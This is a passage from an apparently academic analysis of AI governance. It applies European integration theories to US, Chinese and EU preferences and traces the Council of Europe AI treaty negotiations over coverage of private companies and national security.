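**Picking the moment** works only if governments are already moving towards the change. Before taking office, Delors toured the capitals to test several ideas, including monetary union and a common defence policy. Only the removal of barriers within the internal market had wide support, so he took it up, though he also promoted monetary cooperation without success for nearly a year. Walter Hallstein, the Commission's first president, had judged the moment less well. In 1965 he ignored the advice of better-informed colleagues and tried to link an agreement on farming to central control of the money, which provoked de Gaulle's boycott and led to his losing his post.

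**Building coalitions with firms and parliaments** adds little unless it brings in supporters whom national governments are not already hearing. Moravcsik identifies three situations in which this can happen: the firms that would gain have not organised, ministries listen only to a measure's opponents, or the subject is spread over so many ministries that none sees the whole. Jean Monnet, who had led the High Authority, campaigned for the 1957 Treaty of Rome among trade unions and Socialist parties, but the deciding votes for ratification depended on business, farmers and conservative parties, many of which had organised without him.

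**Interpreting and enforcing the rules afterwards** is the most durable of these powers. It requires a somewhat vague text, legal authority to interpret it, people willing to bring cases, and governments that find it hard to overrule the result. In the early 1960s the Court of Justice held that individuals could rely on Community law in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national law. The treaty did not expressly provide for either, and member governments had told the Court they were opposed. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers are of this kind.

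### Governments as principals

Political scientists often describe the relation between governments and supranational bodies with a model from economics, in which a **principal** delegates a task to an **agent** who knows more about the work and may have different aims. Pollack (1997), in *Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community*, uses this model to move beyond the debate over whether the European Commission simply obeys member governments or has escaped their control. An agent's freedom to pursue its own aims depends on how well its principals can control it, which varies by body and subject.

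Governments control an agent in advance through its **mandate**. They can define the task narrowly, set a time limit or attach instructions, as they did when they authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. But an agent with a narrow mandate must keep asking permission, so it cannot respond quickly to unforeseen events.

Governments also oversee a supranational body's work while it is under way. In the EU, committees of national officials examine many of the Commission's implementing decisions, and some can block them. Governments can also wait for a company or ministry to complain, which political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight, instead of inspecting everything themselves, which they call "police patrol" oversight. Oversight makes governments' influence hard to observe, because a supranational body that is never overruled may be acting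 freely or may be avoiding proposals that governments would reject.

The **voting rule** determines how easily governments can undo what an agent has done. Suppose the seven governments have adopted a rule at 4, and a court with stricter views now interprets it. If five votes are enough to overturn a ruling, the court can go as far as 5, because five governments would vote to overturn anything stricter. If overturning it takes unanimity, the court can go as far as 7, because at least one government prefers any ruling up to that point to a laxer one.

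That second case resembles the Court of Justice's position when it interprets the EU's treaties, which governments can change only by unanimous agreement and ratification in every country. A single government can therefore block an attempt to reverse the Court's interpretation. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet conclude that the Court is better described as a **trustee**, which can govern its own principals without fear of reversal. The Commission is in a weaker position when it interprets an ordinary law, because the governments and the Parliament can amend that law, though they normally need the Commission to propose the amendment.

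### The Single European Act, read both ways

The two schools have argued longest over the Single European Act of 1986, the first major revision of the Treaty of Rome. It committed the member states to completing their internal market by the end of 1992 and introduced qualified majority voting for most of the measures needed. The Commission had proposed the programme in a 1985 policy paper, prepared under the British commissioner Arthur Cockfield, which contained nearly 300 proposals.

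Sandholtz and Zysman's *1992: Recasting the European Bargain* (1989) credits the single market to the Commission's leadership and a coalition of large European firms. It argues that the rise of Japan and the relative decline of the United States made Europeans rethink their position, at a time when national economic strategies had failed and left-wing parties had changed course. In this account, these conditions did not dictate a particular response, but the Commission proposed one and won business support for it. Several events support this account. From 1979 the commissioner Étienne Davignon brought electronics firms together and encouraged the formation of the European Roundtable of Industrialists, a group of company heads. In 1984 the chief executive of Philips published a plan for a single market, "Europa 1990", after working closely with Community officials.

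Moravcsik argues in *Negotiating the Single European Act* (1991) that the Act rested on a bargain among Britain, France and Germany. The bargain became possible when the French government gave up its policy of economic expansion in 1983 and moved closer to its partners' views. Britain wanted a freer market but resisted changes to the treaty. France and Germany overcame that resistance by threatening to go ahead with a "two-track" Europe that would leave Britain behind, a tactic that works the same way as Gruber's go-it-alone power.

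The contents of the deal support this reading. Britain got easier trade in services, Germany and the Benelux countries got simpler customs formalities, and France got a relaxation of the plant-health rules that had hampered its exporters. Delors did not get the monetary and defence policies he wanted, and the governments ignored the European Parliament's draft of an entirely new treaty. The timing makes the business coalition look less like a cause. The Roundtable discouraged the Commission from pursuing the programme just after Cockfield's paper appeared, and became an influential supporter soon after the governments agreed to it.

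By 1999 Moravcsik had partly conceded that supranational officials can change the result. He surveyed the Community's history and found only one major treaty change, the Single European Act, for which no government had made a detailed proposal close to the final agreement before supranational officials did. Most of the measures had sat unused at the Commission for years, but customs forms, food rules, industrial standards and financial services belonged to different ministries, and no minister had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine them. He thinks such a broad programme would probably not have emerged as quickly or as thoroughly without the Commission and the Parliament.

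The remaining dispute is smaller than the titles of the two articles suggest. The Commission had promoted similar packages since 1969, but they made slow progress while the governments' economic policies diverged, so the agreement probably required those policies to converge. The Commission probably made the agreement broader and earlier, but there is little sign that it changed who gained most.

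### Moravcsik's challenge

Moravcsik argues that, in most studies, researchers never ask why governments with millions of employees and long experience of negotiating would need a few officials in Brussels to give them ideas. They pick a successful negotiation in which an official was active and conclude that the official caused the success, without checking whether a government had made the same proposal or could have done so.

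He checked five major agreements: the Treaty of Rome, the common farm policy, the European Monetary System of 1979, the Single European Act and the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU and planned its common currency. He found the officials' efforts generally late, redundant or futile, and sometimes harmful, except in the case of the Single European Act. In the 1950s Monnet preferred an atomic energy community and privately urged leaders to drop the common market, although Germany would not accept the atomic community without it. The German chancellor and the French president designed the European Monetary System in secret, outside the Community's usual channels. Roy Jenkins, then the Commission's president, later estimated his own share of their proposals at less than a quarter, which Moravcsik considers generous. At Maastricht Delors sided with France and Italy on monetary union, but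 Germany won on nearly every point.

This is a fairer test than a single success story because it includes proposals that failed. It is weaker evidence on whether the governments missed anything. Moravcsik infers that they missed nothing, because many proposals were circulating and nobody later complained of lost opportunities, but people would not complain about an idea that had never occurred to anyone.

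He is cautious about applying the result elsewhere. If officials rarely sway negotiations in the EU, where they are strongest, UN officials should do so even less. But the EU's members at that time were a dozen or so rich democracies with capable ministries and decades of practice dealing with one another. Officials may have more to offer in a negotiation among nearly 200 governments, some with hardly any specialists.

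The test also excludes the officials' formal powers, since the Commission has no vote in treaty revision. Pollack's *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (1999) likewise finds that supranational bodies had limited influence on that treaty, where governments were well informed. Pollack warns against applying this finding to daily EU politics, where these bodies have far greater powers.

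### Pierson's reply

Pierson drafted his paper in 1994 and published it in 1996, so he was answering Moravcsik's earlier work. He accepts that governments dominate at any given moment, but argues that studying a single negotiation misses how they lose control over several decades.

He gives four reasons. Politicians care about the next election and give less weight to what an institution will do in twenty years. The effects of policies in a closely connected economy are hard to foresee. Governments change, and new ministers inherit commitments they would not have made. Firms and citizens adapt to the rules, so repealing them or leaving the organisation becomes harder each year.

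Governments could still take the power back once they noticed the loss. But that may require a unanimous vote or a proposal from the Commission they want to restrain, and it may put at risk other parts of the system they value.

Equal pay is his best example. Article 119 of the Treaty of Rome promised men and women equal pay for equal work. It arose from a dispute in which France wanted to harmonise social policy and Germany did not. The negotiators saw it as a gesture to France with no practical effect, and for almost two decades it had none. In the 1970s ministers adopted several directives on equal treatment as an easy response to the women's movement, and the Court of Justice used these directives and Article 119 to build an extensive body of law. An Irish parliamentary committee credited the Community with ending the "marriage bar", which had forced women out of their jobs when they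 married, and with introducing maternity leave.

In 1990 the Court extended the principle to occupational pensions in its *Barber* judgment. Estimates of the cost of applying the ruling to past service ran as high as £40 billion in Britain and 35 billion marks in Germany. After heavy lobbying, all twelve governments agreed to add a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty limiting the ruling's retroactive effect. They could restrain the Court, but it took unanimity and the prospect of a very large bill, and the principle itself survived.

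Moravcsik admitted in 1993 that the Court's decisions went beyond what most governments foresaw or wanted, so the remaining disagreement is about how often this happens outside courts. Pierson's mechanism requires time, a body with some authority of its own and a rule that makes reversal difficult. Organisations that meet once a year and issue recommendations largely lack these conditions, however talented their staff are.

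### Three signs of independent influence

Some evidence can separate a body that mattered from one that was merely present.

A result that no powerful government sought can be evidence that a supranational body changed the outcome. To identify one, the analyst compares the outcome with what governments demonstrably wanted before the talks. It should go beyond what any of them wanted, or settle a point none of them had raised, because ordinary compromise can produce an outcome between two governments' preferences. The EU's workplace safety rules probably qualify, since they were often stricter than any member's existing law. The farm policy of the 1960s does not, because it fits a compromise between France and Germany.

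A supranational body can change the result when it has information that governments lack. Dated drafts are the best evidence of this, because they can show whether a government circulated the same idea earlier. If one did, the body's officials were at most helpful, as at Maastricht, where several governments arrived with complete draft treaties. The internal market programme comes closer to a case where only the body had the information. Governments knew many of the programme's elements, but officials saw that they could form one package.

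**Later use of the body's powers against a government's wishes.** Moravcsik's theory also allows for some of these cases, since a ruling against one country may be what the rest wanted. A minister may even protest in public but be privately glad to have someone else to blame. The evidence that the body itself changed the result is much stronger when most governments opposed a decision and tried to reverse it but could not.

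## Where American, Chinese and European preferences come from

The clearest evidence of what the United States, China and the EU wanted from AI negotiations is their domestic laws and plans, and the lobbying behind them.

### The United States under Biden

President Biden set out his AI policy in an executive order on 30 October 2023, two days before the first AI safety summit opened in Britain. Its principles, according to CERRE, include safety, civil rights, responsible innovation and the federal government's own use of AI. A president can tell federal agencies how to use AI, but he can impose duties on companies only where Congress has given him the power, and Congress has passed no major AI law under any president. Biden could therefore promise other governments much more about American agencies than about American companies.

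Biden had a small win-set, Putnam's term for the range of international agreements that a leader can get approved at home. A treaty on how public authorities use AI would have required little that Biden had not already ordered, but a treaty that imposed duties on companies would probably have needed a new law, which Congress showed no sign of passing.

Biden's government also had a strategic reason to support international rules. CERRE argues that it moved closer to the EU on safety in return for isolating China in global AI governance. This slightly overstates China's isolation, since China also signed the declaration at the 2023 summit.

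### The reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House described AI as a race the United States had to win, and complained that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or been influenced by Chinese companies. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios 2025). Because the plan came before the speech, the refusal was probably a real preference and not just an opening bid.

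Trump took the same position himself on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, at a summit of APEC, a consultative forum of 21 Pacific economies. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "SI", short for superintelligence, is his term for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. The speech came too late to explain most earlier negotiations. Trump also gave it in China a few hours before meeting President Xi Jinping, so he may have been speaking partly to his host. But it matches what his officials had been saying for over a year.

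The US government did not oppose all international cooperation on AI. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

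### What a leader gains from having no rule

A country with the leading AI companies can influence other countries without a treaty. Foreign governments and firms that buy American chips and models also adopt the technical choices built into them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Trump administration's strategy as setting standards in practice by spreading American technology. This gives the United States a good alternative to a negotiated agreement.

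A common rule could also shrink the lead if some countries evaded it. Suppose American companies release each generation of models six months before their Chinese rivals, and a treaty requires a three-month safety review before any release. If everyone complies, the lead stays at six months, although the American companies earn their revenue three months later. If Chinese companies evade the review, the lead falls to three months. A leading country that doubts the rule can be enforced abroad therefore has good reason to oppose it.

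This reasoning leaves out the harm a rule might prevent. Kratsios dismissed existential risk from AI, the possibility that it will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as an "ideological fixation". A government with the same technological lead but more fear of AI could reasonably prefer a treaty. So the American preference rests partly on a belief about risk that the country's economic position cannot explain.

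### Can a theory explain a preference that flips?

A national preference seems to explain little if one election can reverse it. If the only evidence that the American preference changed is that Washington supported common rules in 2024 and rejected them in 2025, then saying it changed just restates the change in policy.

Liberal intergovernmentalists can reply that the causes of the American shift lie in domestic politics. A change of party does not explain it alone, because Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. By 2025, AI was a far more valuable industry, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the race with China look closer, and technology investors had gained influence in the White House. One of them, David Sacks, was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026.

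American institutions made the reversal easy, since a new president can cancel an executive order in a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that even the federal campaign against state AI laws has rested on executive acts rather than a statute. Supporters of regulation had lost the White House but still had influence elsewhere. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models that broadly followed Biden's approach, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill.

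They may regain influence in Washington. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The president still conducts foreign policy, but other governments have reason to discount any American promise or refusal that rests on an executive order. The theory can explain a bargain by the coalition in office at the time, but it cannot predict which coalition will hold office when the agreement has to be carried out.

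### Are AI companies actors in their own right?

American policy also changed without an election. On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. The White House called off the signing roughly three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly raised the industry's fear that voluntary review would become licensing and give China the lead.

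The companies disagreed. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the review system, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped persuade the White House to drop it, though PYMNTS noted that Musk publicly disputed this. A government faction that reportedly included the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the order signed. Outside the government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement wanted mandatory testing. The draft order had the National Security Agency set the classified test for which models it covered.

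Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It allowed review up to a month before release, down from 90 days in the draft, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised safety audits and outside evaluations, again voluntarily. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that American AI policy depends on whom the president spoke to last. That may be true of the timing, but the lobbying moved policy only within a narrow range, since every version left companies free to refuse.

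Liberal intergovernmentalists treat companies as influences on what a government wants. Others instead see the largest companies as independent participants in global governance. CERRE thinks forums of states have limited influence partly because these companies own the technology. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, the American government stayed away but Microsoft and Meta took part. The September 2026 accord looks like a bargain between a government and six companies.

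Companies still need governments for most of what they want. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Its market power could not substitute for a licence. Governments also influence companies. Trump pressed Nvidia's board in November 2026 to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board did so. At the UN, Microsoft and Meta had no vote, and Meta urged other countries to follow the White House's plan.

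A company is an independent party to a negotiation when it can deliver the result itself. OpenAI can promise to test its models, and no government can make that promise for it. But OpenAI cannot ratify a treaty, write another country's law or license chip exports. Large companies are therefore independent parties to voluntary commitments, while in treaties and legislation they mostly influence the positions governments take.

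### China: development, control and a seat at the table

Chinese companies have much less room to act independently. In its 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and treated private firms as instruments for getting there. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI between 2021 and 2023. CERRE follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in tracing such policies to the Communist Party's pursuit of economic growth and social stability, on which its hold on power depends. These policies began well before the main AI negotiations, so they are better evidence of China's preferences than its diplomacy is.

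The Global AI Governance Initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, called for equal rights to develop AI, open-source technology and a stronger voice for developing countries. It opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", which would cover the chip export controls the United States had introduced a year earlier. It also asked foreign AI suppliers to obey local law and supported talks on an international AI institution within the UN framework. China would gain from each of these positions because it was behind the United States in AI, wanted access to foreign technology and did not want outsiders to question its political controls.

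Later statements added offers to poorer countries. In July 2025, the government called AI an "international public good" in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025). A year later in Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). He also announced that a new Chinese-backed AI organisation had been established.

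Xi asked governments to align their AI rules and technical standards more closely and to agree on a global framework "at an early date". This goes further than the policy CERRE had described two months earlier, when it found no express Chinese call for harmonised rules worldwide. But Xi wanted the framework to rest on consensus, which would let China refuse anything that threatened its domestic controls. All these texts best fit a Chinese preference for having a say in global rules while remaining free to set its own at home.

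China's support for open source may not be permanent. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer describes open source as an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology, but notes that more capable models are costlier to train and riskier to release freely. In the same piece, Rebecca Arcesati cites media reports of possible limits on access to Chinese open-source models. If China caught up with the United States, it would gain less from sharing its models and have more reason to protect them.

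Xi's interest in safety seems to be growing for a related reason. Arcesati says the Shanghai speech contains Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu argues in the same forum that Chinese leaders saw the dangers of advanced models as distant while their own models lagged, and now have to take them more seriously. She leaves open whether the change is sincere. The next evidence of that will come from what China does at home, such as whether it tests its models more strictly before release.

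### The European Union: one market and one law

The EU based its AI Act mainly on its power to harmonise national laws for the internal market. Without a single EU law, a company selling AI across the bloc might eventually have faced 27 sets of rules. The second motive was to protect personal data and fundamental rights. American firms also bear most of the cost of regulating the largest models, because Europe has many businesses that use AI but few that build leading models.

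The Commission also hoped that other countries would adopt rules like the AI Act. European firms could then sell abroad without redesigning their products and buy foreign AI that already met European requirements. The Commission's model was the EU's data protection law, which many foreign companies and governments had copied. Bradford named this process the "Brussels effect".

Years of criticism and lobbying help to explain why the EU softened its approach. Businesses and other critics had called the AI Act too cautious since the Commission proposed it in 2021, and in 2023 two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied against strict rules for models. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, urged the EU in a report for the Commission to cut back its AI rules to encourage innovation. The Commission proposed amendments in November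 2025, and the governments and Parliament agreed on a version in May 2026. Among other changes, it postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, because the necessary standards were not ready.

American officials also pressed the EU, and Helberg said in Brussels in April 2026 that its rules were driving American companies away. But the wish for lighter rules originated within the EU, since Draghi's report came out two months before Trump's re-election. American pressure may have affected how quickly the EU acted on that wish.

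The EU is an awkward case for liberal intergovernmentalism because its preference in global talks already results from a bargain among governments, the Parliament and the Commission. The Commission wrote the first draft of the AI Act and gained new supervisory powers from the final law. Taking "the European preference" as given therefore leaves out one stage at which a supranational body may have had influence.

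### How the preferences compare

Public opinion does not explain these differences very well. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. On average, rules that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than rules that put innovation first. Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety, which is nearly the opposite of their government's policy. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans showed no clear preference, and Germans preferred international rules.

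Moravcsik would expect this when a few firms have a great deal at stake and each member of the public has only a little. However, the survey included only one EU country, Germany, and asked people to choose between imaginary proposals whose consequences they would not have to accept.

CERRE compares governments by how much they control AI themselves and how much power private companies hold. The table adds what each wants internationally.

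| Government | Control by the state | Power of companies | Preferred international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States under Biden | Growing, through executive action | Concentrated; competition lawsuits aimed to reduce it | Shared safety aims with allies |
| United States since July 2025 | Strong direction in the name of national security | Large, but the state expects them to serve national goals | Cooperation on American terms |
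| China | Strong | Subordinate to the state | A UN-centred system |
| European Union | Strong, through legislation | Concentrated and mostly foreign; competition law aims to reduce it | Rules compatible with its own |

CERRE concludes that the United States has moved towards the Chinese model. The September accord, signed after that study appeared, complicates this conclusion because the White House left companies to police themselves. Trump's intervention at Nvidia fits the conclusion better. His government intervenes strongly in particular cases but has avoided general rules, so foreign negotiators have little American law to align their own with.

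The middle powers favour common rules largely because they cannot control the leading companies alone. If one of them imposed strict rules by itself, the burden would fall mostly on its own smaller firms. Foreign companies would keep much of the profit from AI, and the country's citizens would still bear some of the harm. The middle powers also want to stay close to the United States. Britain, Japan and Singapore were among nine countries that joined the United States on 15 November 2026 in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Four days later Trump told APEC that he would not allow global regulation.

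## The Council of Europe treaty and the dispute over private companies

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, formally the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires the states that join it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiating governments argued mostly about whether those duties should extend to private companies and to national security. The United States had no vote but got its way on companies, though it gave in to the European Union on national security.

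GPPi has published the fullest account of the talks. Its lead author, Wade Hoxtell, interviewed seven people in the summer of 2025, including a government negotiator, a Commission official and two members of the negotiating committee's bureau. They were recalling events more than a year old, and outsiders cannot check their memories against official minutes. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova reports in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the committee's secretariat told her that governments' positions are not public. But the committee released several drafts, which show when the main clauses changed.

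### Forty-six votes and a closed drafting room

In 2022 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents its 46 member governments, gave a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence the job of negotiating the treaty. Each member state had a vote. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven other states that took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Observers could argue and propose wording but could not vote. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. China, India and Russia did not take part.

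Another 68 observers came from industry, universities and campaign groups. They could attend the plenary sessions, but governments did the drafting in a group open only to states. Officials told GPPi that this made the work faster and the discussion franker, because delegations' positions had been leaking to the press. The United States and Britain pushed for the closed group. The Commission at first favoured an open one, but dropped its objection after some EU governments supported the closed group. Campaigners received drafts with little time to comment, and confidentiality rules limited what they could show their own members.

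### How the Commission gained time

The committee's chair and secretariat had a first draft ready by the end of June 2022. The Commission could not negotiate on it without a mandate from the EU's governments, which were still arguing about the AI Act. According to GPPi's interviewees, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the mandate arrived in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023, and the delay annoyed other delegations.

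The Commission had good reason to wait, because a treaty finished early could have contradicted the AI Act or limited what its drafters could write. The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 and the committee completed the treaty the same month, so by the final stage the Commission knew almost exactly what EU law would require. Several of the Act's ideas also appear in the treaty, including duties proportionate to risk and supervised environments for testing new systems.

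The Commission's influence on the treaty is weaker evidence of supranational power than it seems. The Commission could delay the talks because 27 of the 46 voting states belonged to the EU, and few of the others wanted a treaty without them. It used the delay to get instructions from the EU governments. By the time ideas from the AI Act reached the treaty, those governments also supported them, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to the Commission itself.

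### Opt-in or opt-out

The early drafts covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", a phrase Stoyanova finds in both versions of the first text. Governments had removed it by July 2023, a few months after serious bargaining began. The officials who wrote the first draft had included companies, but drafting gave the officials little lasting influence because no rule protected their text from amendment.

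The governments then had to settle whether the treaty would cover companies by default. Under an **opt-out** model, it would cover them unless a government exempted them, and under an **opt-in** model, only if a government chose to include them. A government could reach the same legal position under either model, but under the opt-out, one that wanted to exempt its companies from a human rights treaty would have had to announce it.

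The EU wanted the opt-out model, which was closer to the AI Act. Commission officials argued that AI could threaten people's rights whoever used it, and that the treaty should make clear that companies had responsibilities too. Campaign groups also wanted companies covered and thought most of the risk came from the private sector.

The United States said from the start that it could accept binding duties only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. The Biden administration could not promise to regulate all companies because Congress had given the executive branch power over government contractors but not over companies in general. This limit does not explain why the administration rejected an opt-out, which would have let it lawfully exempt the companies it could not regulate. Its objection must have been at least partly political, because it would have had to make the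 exemption in public.

Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position. Of the three, only Britain was a member state of the Council of Europe, with a vote, and could have blocked a consensus. The talks deadlocked at a plenary in January 2024. The law firm Akin reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that these countries and Israel had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies.

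The companies themselves were fairly quiet. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but GPPi's interviewees recalled that industry representatives saw early on that the treaty would affect them little. American firms expected no new duties, and firms operating in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Liberal intergovernmentalists would expect producers to lobby hard when they have a lot to lose, but these companies had little at stake, perhaps because the US government was already defending their position.

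Article 3 of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, contains the final wording. Each party must apply the treaty in full to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures".

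GPPi describes this as a victory for the opt-in model. That is broadly right, although a pure opt-in would have imposed no duty regarding companies. The duty is binding, but the explanatory report allows governments to meet it with voluntary measures and without new law. A government that relied on an industry code of conduct could probably argue that it had complied.

The Commission's main gain was a requirement that each party declare which of the two routes it will take when it signs or ratifies. Governments can change their declarations later, so the drafters hoped that some would extend the treaty to companies over time. GPPi also credits the EU's resistance with bringing government contractors under the treaty. This seems to give the EU too much credit, because the same report shows that the Americans were willing to include them from the beginning.

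As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database showed declarations on private companies from only three of the 21 signatories. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States had made no declaration and need not make one unless it ratifies.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover companies. On 18 April 2024 it approved the draft unanimously but regretted the imbalance between the duties of public and private bodies, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The ministers had to obtain the Assembly's opinion before adopting the treaty but did not have to follow it.

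### National security

The Americans wanted the stricter rule on national security. They argued that democracies should not use security as an excuse to disregard human rights. They also expected the treaty to become a global standard, and did not want countries such as China to join it while leaving their security services free to use AI as they liked.

The Commission could not agree to this. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not clearly exclude national security. EU governments insisted on excluding both, since the EU's treaties leave national security to them. After winning that exclusion, they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Council of Europe treaty. Article 3 therefore does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests. A separate clause excludes national defence, which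 the Council of Europe's statute has always placed outside its work.

Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and GPPi counts that wording as a success for campaign groups. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of AI systems that also have security uses.

The American worry about China was also less serious than it sounded. A state that did not help write the treaty can join only after it takes effect, and only if every existing party agrees. A single party could therefore keep China out, but the United States would have that power only if it ratified the treaty.

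### Why Washington won one dispute and lost the other

The members could have outvoted the United States on the wording but could not have made it sign. It could do without a deal, since it would have kept its existing law. The EU, by contrast, wanted American participation more than strict wording. According to GPPi, the Commission and at least eight EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text.

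The AI Act helps to explain that choice. Suppose that the value of each outcome, compared with having no treaty, is as follows.

| Outcome | Value to the EU | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out text, United States stays out | 1 | 0 |
| Opt-out text, United States signs | 5 | −1 |
| Opt-in text, United States signs | 4 | 2 |

The figures are invented, but their order follows from the positions each side took. The EU wants the middle outcome, but the United States would do better by staying out. The EU must therefore choose between 1 and 4, so it accepts the opt-in text.

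Without the AI Act, a strict treaty would have given Europeans new protection against companies. If that protection was worth another 4 to the EU, a strict treaty without the Americans would have been worth 5, while the opt-in text would still have been worth 4. The EU would then have done better to keep the strict text and let the Americans leave.

This complicates the usual prediction that a better outside option brings better terms. The AI Act improved the EU's position without a treaty, because it would protect Europeans whatever happened in Strasbourg, but it also left the EU with little to gain from strict wording. The treaty's remaining benefit was the participation of other countries, and the Americans could withhold theirs. The scope clause was also hard to divide in the way the Nash formula assumes. The Commission's compensation was the duty to make a declaration, which was a very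 small burden for Washington.

The same reasoning explains why the United States lost on national security. Duties on companies could have made the treaty worse for the United States than no treaty, so its threat to leave was credible. An exemption for security agencies imposed no duties, and the Biden administration still preferred a treaty with one to no treaty. The EU's refusal was credible too, because its governments' position was public in the AI Act.

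In Putnam's terms, each side won on the issue where it faced the tightest domestic constraints. A simpler explanation is that the side that wanted less regulation won both disputes, as Moravcsik's early lowest-common-denominator theory would predict. It is hard to distinguish between the two explanations with a single treaty. However, the declaration and the general duty to address private risks go slightly beyond what the most reluctant government wanted, which counts a little in favour of Putnam's explanation.

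### What breadth cost in depth

Negotiators faced a trade-off between depth (how precise and demanding the treaty's duties are) and breadth (how many countries might join). The 2022 draft contained specific rights for people affected by AI, including a right to see relevant records and a right to have a human review a decision. Negotiators had given up both by July 2023.

The right to know that one is dealing with a machine lasted longer. The July 2023 draft still gave it to "any person" and, where appropriate, offered the option of dealing with a human instead. The final treaty drops that option and only requires each party to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified.

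Campaign groups had also asked for outright bans on some uses of AI. The treaty leaves that decision to each government, which must assess whether a ban is needed. Most research and development is exempt until a system becomes available for use. But campaigners helped secure a duty to assess and reduce risks to human rights and democracy, which became Article 16.

American pressure accounts for only part of this. In 2020, before the negotiations, an expert committee of the Council of Europe had argued for a framework convention, a type of treaty that states broad principles and leaves the details to each country. The committee argued that detailed rules on AI might be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation and that more states would join a flexible treaty. Stoyanova also disputes the assumption that abstract duties are necessarily weak. The treaty's parties must interpret it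 consistently with human rights law, and she thinks its principles could guide the development of that law, including at the European Court of Human Rights. That may happen in Europe, but it would help people outside the Court's jurisdiction much less.

The EU did get somewhat wider participation in return. Of the eleven observer states, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Signing commits a state to little, though, and none of the five has ratified.

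### Ratifications and the American position since 2025

The EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EU countries gave up very little by joining, because they will keep applying EU rules in their dealings with one another.

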